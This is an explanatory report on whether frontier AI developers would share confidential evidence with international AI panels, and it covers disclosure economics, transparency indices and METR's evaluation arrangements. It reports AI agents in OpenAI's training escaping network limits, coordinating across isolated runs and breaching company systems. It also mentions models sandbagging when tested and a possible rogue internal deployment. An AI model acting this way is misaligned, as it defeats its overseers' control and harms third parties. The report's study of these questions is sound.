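# Why frontier AI developers would or would not share confidential evidence with international panels

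## What international panels need and what developers keep private

International scientific panels on artificial intelligence (AI) are groups of experts from many countries who assess, at the request of governments, what AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how well the known safeguards work. The two main ones are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025, and the group that writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Both work from published research, but frontier AI developers hold much of the information they want. These companies train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. According to the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, the private sector accounted for 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 (Independent International Scientific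 Panel on AI, 2026). Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13.

These companies publish a good deal about their models but also withhold a lot. Confidential evidence here means anything a developer has not published about its models, tests, incidents or internal practices. Neither panel can compel a company to share any of it.

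### Two panels that review existing research

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, sets the UN panel's powers and limits. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the US voting against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, which have been contentious since Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel issues one report a year and shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need.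 It does not cover military AI or make recommendations. The members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, and the UN (2026) expects their first comprehensive one in 2027.

The Assembly asked the panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution does not empower the panel to demand data from companies or states, or set out how members should receive, store or protect confidential information. Members may "consult informally with external experts". The private sector appears only once, in a paragraph encouraging companies and others to support the panel through voluntary contributions. If a developer wanted to share a confidential file, the mandate would therefore provide no rules on who could read it or how they could use it. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting outside experts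 and stakeholders, according to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). That mechanism could include such rules, though Bengio did not mention any.

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and less formal. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio chairs it too. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, advised on the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, supplies part of the secretariat. The report describes itself as a "synthesis of the existing research", which is close to the UN wording. Companies do take part as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though no Chinese developer is listed. But reviewing a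 draft is a limited form of cooperation, because a reviewer can correct a claim without supplying the data that would prove it.

The UN panel wrote in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests of their own products, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. Without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the panel wrote, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Ressa made a similar point at the launch. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the press briefing, she told reporters that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

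The two panels did not reach this view entirely separately. The UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the goodwill passage, and Ressa told the General Assembly that her panel had relied on that report's synthesis. Still, the dependence on developers is visible in the main developments the report lists since its first edition. Its evidence that attackers use AI in real cyber operations includes security analyses by AI companies, and its evidence on biological weapons includes pre-release tests that led several companies to add safeguards in 2025. In both cases, the report carefully relays what the companies found out about themselves.

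### What the missing evidence would settle

Developers do not have all the evidence the panels lack. The UN panel also says it cannot yet judge the effects of the AI supply chain or how well governance instruments work in practice, and no developer has those answers. At the briefing, Bengio proposed more funding for research outside the leading companies as a remedy. Developers could narrow the gaps concerning unreleased models, test results, incident logs, raw model reasoning, security practices, internal use of AI, and usage data.

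A panel that sees only released models describes the frontier as it stood some time ago. The UN panel could report from public scores that the best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, but not how the best unreleased model did. Access to unreleased models would let experts say how far ahead those models are and what governments should expect next. It would also let experts study how the models work internally. Researchers have trained classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if the developer grants them deeper access. They can check it on their own with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but only after the model is released.

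Test results matter most where a developer has made a judgement call. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies the result. In the biological case, the companies added safeguards because testing could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help a novice develop a weapon. From that statement alone, a panel cannot tell whether the model came close to giving such help or the test was inconclusive and the company was being cautious. The full record would include the tasks, the scores, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the company's unpublished tests. With it, a panel could judge how strong the evidence of danger is and compare developers. The panel would still need some caution, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and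 may perform below their ability.

A good recent example for incident logs involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the incident in its September 2026 thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief says that between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. For the brief, the panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the third-party evaluator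 METR, and wider research.

If the companies had stayed silent, the panel would have had little more than press reports and entries in public databases, such as the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). The entry's short AI-generated summary lists breaches at Hugging Face and at another company, Modal, but then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. A reader cannot tell how both can be true. OpenAI's logs could explain this, and could also show how many runs passed without trouble and how many agents tried the same thing and failed. With logs from several developers, a panel could estimate how often such breaches happen and whether they happen more as models improve, which it cannot do from one case. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

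Raw model reasoning might help settle an argument about the same incident. Current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. In the brief, the panel wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the input, and that nobody should read intentions into it. Selected excerpts are not enough to decide between these readings. Complete reasoning records, compared with what each agent did next, could at least show whether the stated plans predict the actions. Someone monitoring an agent needs to know this whether or not the agent has anything like a mind.

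Tucker and colleagues' larger complaint is that the panel has presented a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight as a property of the model. The panel does address this reading. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes lapses in basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson", and the "more insidious and grave concern" as the possibility that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. How much weight each explanation deserves depends partly on what the network rules allowed, who was watching the alerts, and how soon anyone stepped in. With the internal records, a panel could say whether ordinary competent security would have stopped the agents, but those records would also be the most useful ones to the next attacker.

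Outsiders cannot easily judge how much developers' internal use of AI speeds up their research. Bengio told reporters that AI already writes the vast majority of the code for the next generation of AI, using versions available only inside the companies. If AI speeds up AI research enough, each generation could arrive faster than the last. Some people at the companies think this could be 18 months to two years away, while Bengio says he is agnostic. The share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster research has become, because the time saved on writing code may be spent checking it. A panel would want to know how long comparable projects took before and after developers adopted AI, which steps still have to wait for a person, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI runs. With this information, it could estimate the acceleration instead of only describing scenarios,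 which is all it can do at present.

Usage data would help answer less dramatic questions, such as how people use chatbots for health and how AI affects jobs. The UN panel reports that one in four chatbot conversations relate to health or wellness, but it cites a study of a single chatbot. Comparable figures from several developers would show whether this holds across products and countries. On jobs, the panel compares a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among young US workers in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect, and it attributes the difference to institutions. With data on who uses AI for which tasks in each country, researchers could test a simpler explanation, that people use the tools differently. Ressa suggested giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access that preserves users' privacy. Developers do not yet have a common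 standard for such analysis.

### Who receives the evidence

Whether a developer would share any of this evidence depends largely on who is asking. A company that publishes its evidence chooses the timing and wording, but it also gives the evidence to rivals, plaintiffs and attackers, and cannot take it back. Published evidence is the easiest case for a panel because the panel's mandate covers public material.

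Unlike an international panel, a developer's home government can require disclosure by law, protect what it receives under its own secrecy rules, and act on what it learns. At the July briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter reminded the co-chairs that the US government had taken away two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had reinstated them only the night before. No panel can do that to a company, so developers have less to fear from a panel but can also ignore it more easily.

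A developer that hires an evaluator chooses who receives its evidence and negotiates the terms. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that METR said its review would be brief and would cover a specific set of questions, not a full investigation of root causes. Whatever an evaluator then publishes becomes existing research, which a panel may use. METR's findings reached the September brief this way, but a panel that relies on such findings is constrained by whatever limits the company and the evaluator agreed on.

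Handing evidence directly to a multinational panel is the least familiar option and probably the least comfortable for a developer. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Bengio told the General Assembly that every member had full access to the drafts and meetings of every working group. That access is sensible for writing a joint report, but it makes confidential evidence hard to protect. The UN also does not review or approve the panel's findings, so no UN official could promise a company that a sensitive passage would be removed before publication. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar difficulty, because its consolidated draft goes to government nominees from many countries and to reviewers at competing companies. A writer who learned something in confidence would have to leave it out or ask readers to accept a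 claim they cannot check.

A developer might share confidential evidence, such as incident logs, with a panel to earn a reputation for candour, correct a mistaken finding before governments act on it, obtain lighter regulation or entry to a market, or learn from rivals' accidents if the rivals share too. It might refuse because the evidence could be used in a lawsuit, show competitors how it trains and tests its models, leak to attackers or foreign states, or support a report whose conclusions it thinks are wrong. Sharing could also break its own government's rules on what may leave the country. The company that shared would bear most of these harms, while some of the benefits, such as better-informed governments, would go equally to companies that shared nothing.

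## Reputation and the decision to disclose

A developer that shares confidential evidence may earn a reputation for candour, and one that refuses may appear to be hiding something. How much this matters depends on what outsiders conclude from silence. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly in sellers and listed companies. Their models are also useful for thinking about AI developers, though the assumptions fit some kinds of evidence much better than others.

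### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may leave the label blank or vague but may not lie, and anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

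If every company stays silent and the public assumes that each is average, the best companies gain by showing their evidence. Once they do, the average of the remaining silent companies drops, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that data are missing.

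Outsiders can verify some of a developer's claims about its AI model more easily than others. Grossman contrasts a doctor's medical school, which a patient can check, with the claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check. A developer's statement that its model poses an acceptable risk is closer to the second claim. A score on a named test is closer to the first if an outsider can rerun the test, but an international panel cannot do that on an unreleased model. Grossman's solution for claims that buyers cannot verify is a warranty. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they grow suspicious of a seller who will not guarantee against it. For a developer, the equivalent would be agreeing in advance to a penalty if a later incident contradicted its claims.

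### Why companies stay silent anyway

Disclosure usually has a cost, for instance because competitors can use the information. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled a manager who bears such a cost and so reveals only news good enough to outweigh it. Investors know this, so they stop treating silence as proof of the worst, since the silent companies include middling ones as well as bad ones. As Richarson summarised the result in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), a higher cost raises the threshold for revealing news. Zhu, in lecture slides on the same model, adds that the cost could fall over time and lower the threshold, which might explain why some companies report late. A panel could use this by asking about models that a company has already replaced. That evidence would be less useful to competitors, but also to the panel.

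Managers also withhold information that competitors could not exploit, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Dye (1985) asked why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. One explanation is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has a forecast at all. Suppose one company in four has no evidence, and the evidence of the others is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Companies whose evidence falls below one third will then stay silent. Half of all companies are silent, and these are split equally between companies with no evidence and companies hiding theirs. The public cannot tell the two groups apart and rates every silent company at one third, so a company with evidence worth 0.2 does better by staying silent.

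A panel that receives no test results from an AI developer may reasonably doubt whether any exist. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people to cause harm. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies and found that none had run these trials on the flagship models they assessed. A developer that sends a panel no uplift results may therefore have none to send. Asking each developer to list the tests it has run, without the results, would remove much of this doubt and reveal little confidential information.

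### A worked example

A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how these forces combine. Let x be how reassuring a company's evidence is, with companies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and assume the public knows that every company has such evidence. The public rates a company that discloses at its true x, and a silent company at the average x of all the silent ones. Disclosing harms a company by c, measured on the same scale as the rating. The example requires c to be below 0.5, the gap between the best company and the average one, because above that not even the best company would disclose.

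If all companies below some threshold t stay silent, the public rates them at t/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, where c is the cost of disclosing. This gives t = 2c. With c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and 60% of companies stay silent. A reward of 0.1 for disclosing lowers the net cost to 0.2 and the silent share to 40%. The threshold falls by twice the reward because each company that starts to disclose lowers the public's rating of those that remain silent.

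A panel that handles confidential evidence would not publish each company's results, but suppose it reveals which companies took part. The public cannot tell the participants apart, so it gives them all the same rating. If the companies above t join, the public rates them at (1 + t)/2 and the others at t/2, so the gain from joining is 0.5 whatever the value of t. At a cost of 0.3, every company would join, including the 60% that would not have published anything. Weak companies gain from being rated together with strong ones. The strongest company gets a rating of 0.5 instead of 1, and would rather publish its own evidence if it could do so at the same cost.

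That is too optimistic, because evidence given to a panel may leak or end up in court, where unfavorable evidence harms a company more than favorable evidence does. Suppose the expected harm is L(1 − x), which falls from L for the worst company (x = 0) to zero for the best (x = 1). A company now joins only if 0.5 is at least c + L(1 − x), so companies with x below t = 1 − (0.5 − c)/L stay out. With c = 0.3 and L = 0.4, the worse half of companies stay out, and a panel would most want to see their evidence.

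A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from specified consequences if it shares information in a specified way. Such a rule could reduce L. If it halved L to 0.2, every company would join, although the worst one would neither gain nor lose by doing so. A reward could have the same effect, but it would have to be worth 0.2 to every participant, including those that would have joined without it.

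The result depends heavily on what people believe about the companies that stay out. A gain of 0.5 requires the public to know which companies had the chance to join, notice which ones declined, and draw the full conclusion about them. If people changed their opinion only half as much, the gain would be 0.25, less than the 0.3 a company loses by joining, and no company would join however good its evidence was. The first volunteer could also gain nothing if the public takes it for an average company. The public also learns less from a refusal when the company has a respectable reason for it, such as a national security rule.

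The example also assumes a single audience that agrees on which evidence is favorable. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A regulator may see this as evidence of danger, and a customer or investor as evidence of a strong product. Developers may therefore gain from publishing some results that look alarming, so a panel should not assume that the results they withhold are always the most alarming.

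### What companies have shared so far

The Index allows a rough check of this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence and survey answers for it up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the companies' grades for information sharing with four things that each company did or did not do. The G7/OECD report is part of a voluntary scheme that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs for the G7. In the Seoul commitments, made at a 2024 summit, signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they will handle severe risks.

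| Company | Information-sharing grade | Answered the survey | Filed a G7/OECD report | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No | No | No | No |
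| xAI | D | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D- | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | D- | No | No | Yes | No |

The wide gap between grades of B- and D+ suggests that unravelling is not working well, because it should lead the companies just behind the leaders to catch up. Meta has risen from sixth to fourth place overall since the previous edition, but xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the survey. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments without publishing the framework they require, which suggests that signing alone demands little of a company.

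The grades are a rough measure of openness. Answering the survey, filing the report and signing the commitments all count towards a company's grade, so we should expect them to correlate with it. The reviewers also considered each company's stance on regulation and whether it had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. As in Dye's problem, a D may mean that a company is hiding its safety work or that it has done little. Several companies with low grades also release their model weights, which gives outsiders another way to study them.

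In the Index's survey, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. It could have left the survey unanswered, as four companies did, so companies disclose at least some unflattering information when they risk little by doing so. In another case from the Index, xAI began to publish the system prompts of its Grok chatbot, the standing instructions that shape how it answers, after two incidents in 2025. Unauthorised changes to the prompts had led Grok to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. xAI seems to have been repairing its reputation with a disclosure that gave away little. However, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, xAI had not updated the published prompts since December.

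### Promises to share

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

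One of the commitments was to share information on risks with other companies and governments. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven earned the point for a forum that actually shares information on risks. Nine earned the point for sharing with other companies, and two for sharing with governments: OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements letting the Institute test their models directly. This fits the worked example fairly well, since companies join readily when membership requires little of them and nobody outside sees what they contribute.

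However, a zero in this study means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and they may lack the authority to reveal what they tell a government. A company that regularly briefs officials in confidence could therefore still score zero. Silence is also not always strategic. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but eight of the 16 scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company that runs such a programme has every reason to advertise it.

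Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, scored an average of 74% on their White House commitments, against 41% for the other signatories. Reputation could explain part of the difference, because well-known developers have more to lose. But they also have more staff and money, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories' existing practices already matched the commitments more closely. The White House did not set up a way to monitor what the companies did, so the scores cannot be used to determine how much the commitments changed their behavior.

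Vague promises are a further problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. By Grossman's reasoning, readers should treat such a phrase as no promise to pause. Companies that intended to pause would then have a reason to say so plainly. Few do, which suggests either that readers are more generous than this or that companies value the freedom to decide later more than the credit for a firm promise. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

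Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to have some effect, citing research suggesting that companies often respond to it, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also calculate that a company adopting the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so companies still have much they could copy from each other.

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. The reviewers criticised them for this, yet the four companies hold the top four places in the ranking. Reputation does little to hold companies to their commitments if it depends on comparison with rivals who are weakening theirs too.

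### The G7/OECD reporting scheme

The closest parallel to a panel that reveals only who took part is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, the G7/OECD scheme in the table. It began in February 2025, and participating organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage risk. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first round, in which 24 organisations had filed reports by late November 2025. Only a few were frontier AI developers, and the others included telecoms operators, IT firms and start-ups. According to the Index, the three Chinese companies did not file because they are based outside the G7. The rules are somewhat wider than that, and organisations in Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea took part. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not file either, although they are based in G7 countries.

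The OECD publishes every report in full, but Bogen and colleagues conclude that outsiders may still find it hard to see which companies have stronger practices. That gives companies hoping to build trust less reason to take part. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some described a whole company while others mixed in details of particular models. Most did not clearly separate what an organisation already did from what it planned, and they rarely included figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues also found that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail and rely on links to documents they have already published.

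Bogen and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to support closer comparison if it would expose gaps. They also report that objections to a proposal for scoring the reports came up when University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations. A company with average practices has good reason to object, because a score would end the shared reputation it benefits from.

Companies that don't file a report appear to face little penalty. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework filed one, though all 17 almost certainly knew about it. Of the 110 people in the AI community who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. If specialists know this little, few customers will notice which companies have not filed. None of these studies measured whether Meta,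 xAI or Mistral lost business, recruits or goodwill by not filing. Companies may also file for reasons other than reputation, since preparing a report can help them find gaps in their own practices and settle who is responsible for what.

Bogen and colleagues recommend stating which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it and what they found. That would make the reports easier to verify, more like the apples in Grossman's example, which anyone can count. They also suggest that governments and large customers count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, partnerships or funding. This reward would not depend on the public noticing which companies had not taken part.

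## Terms on which companies already share confidential evidence

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, far more than the G7/OECD questionnaire asks for. METR tested the most capable models in use inside the four companies, collected confidential information from the companies, and published its conclusions without needing their approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms, which are probably the closest thing to a working model for a panel that wants confidential evidence.

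Such access was new in January 2026, when Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even the best outside assessments of AI made little use of non-public information, which auditors in older industries rely on heavily. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a way to describe what an evaluator gets that same month, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal computations, and white-box access adds the rest and lets evaluators retrain the model. Information can include training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Time ranges from none before release to more than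 20 working days. The lowest of their three levels, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information, and the highest, AL3, combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

The METR pilot only partly fits AL1. By METR's description, its staff queried the models and read raw chains of thought, which counts as black-box access, but they received much more information than AL1 implies. The additional information is encouraging for an international panel, which does no testing of its own and needs facts about models more than access to them.

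### How the METR pilot worked

The pilot depended on agreements between METR and the participating companies. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised it on structuring the assessment and negotiating the agreements. There was no template for the process, and METR thanked company staff for their effort in working it out.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. A later paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), adds that the companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they also told METR about some incidents in private and gave it information about model architecture.

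The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models at launch, because it thinks this works better for risks that arise while a model is still in internal use. The choice may also have made the pilot easier for companies to accept, since an assessment that is not tied to a launch cannot delay one.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which confidential facts about itself METR could publish, and it could have a fact removed or anonymized. METR wrote the public report, which runs to over 300 pages, from the approved facts, its own tests and public material. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish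 a report at all.

The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR declares that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. This is useful because readers learn whether the gaps matter without learning what is in them. But it depends entirely on METR's judgement. METR calls its decisions about which redactions to mention subjective, and acknowledges that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

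Any company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved confidential information for publication. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. These four companies stayed, although METR's main finding was that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

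Because companies could leave silently, it is also hard to interpret who was missing. No Chinese developer appears in the report, and neither do xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral. Any of them might have refused, joined and then left, or never been invited. METR's website lists Amazon with the four participants as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, which could mean this pilot or separate work. METR made joining less risky by keeping refusals private, but in doing so it gave up most of the reputational pressure on companies to take part.

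METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the result. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Avoiding comparisons presumably helped METR recruit companies, since participants in the G7/OECD scheme objected to having their reports scored. But comparing developers is one of the main things a panel would want to do.

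METR can still be openly critical of a single company. In early 2026 Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, and METR (2026) published a review that also covered the material Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The relationship continued, and METR's *Updates* page lists October and November reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

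### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The first one took place at Anthropic in March 2026, after an Anthropic employee proposed it separately from the pilot. One METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to act on the findings. Anthropic did act on at least some of them, and fixed one fault within 24 hours.

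METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of its assessment at OpenAI, which had a harder subject because it followed the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify questions about the data and then to provide a fuller set of records, which brought the total to six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

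OpenAI defined the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope covered seven questions. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. Within those limits, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The evaluators also had so much text to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

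METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI used this right to protect intellectual property. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of model reasoning; OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Almost everything METR learned at OpenAI was non-public, so in principle OpenAI could have redacted the findings themselves. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that it knew during drafting and redaction that its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident.

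The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators with ongoing access. As Charnock and colleagues describe the plan, evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not a finding because it was unfavourable. This right to redact is narrower than the one OpenAI had in August. OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

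The companies can revise these public promises, but some further access has followed. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR published the results in October. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, which is among the evidence the UN panel lacked.

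Amodei says the reason to embed evaluators is that they are key to verifying whether developers follow their own safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments may build confidence in safety claims and add expertise, but it leaves their timing and depth to the developer. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an evaluator who finds a fault early can also save a company a lot of money.

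### Testing agreements with governments

Developers also voluntarily share unreleased models with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute). OpenAI and Anthropic had US testing agreements by 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). Meta is in neither group. In August the White House went through a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Outsiders therefore know more about who takes part in the US arrangements than about the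 standard the government applies.

The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in 2026 it contributed an evaluation to the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. American companies therefore share unreleased models with a foreign government body, and the recipient's nationality does not by itself rule out sharing. But this is one institute in a closely allied country, and most of the evidence it receives concerns a specific model and specific risks.

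In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compiled a table of the terms on which companies let outsiders test models before release. The table groups government institutes with private evaluators, and most of its entries come from the companies' own statements.

| Company | Longest access before release | Deepest access | When evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Less than a week (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Early version of the model | After company review and possible redaction |
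| OpenAI | 2 to 3 weeks | Model without safety training or filters | With prior approval, or freely if they test the released model independently |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 5 weeks | Model with safety filters off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | More than 5 weeks | Model without safety training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Not stated | Model without safety training or filters | Without approval, once the model is out |

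The figure for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues' January paper and applies to the UK institute and to Apollo Research, a private evaluator. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under China's industry ministry, on what the company called general safety issues.

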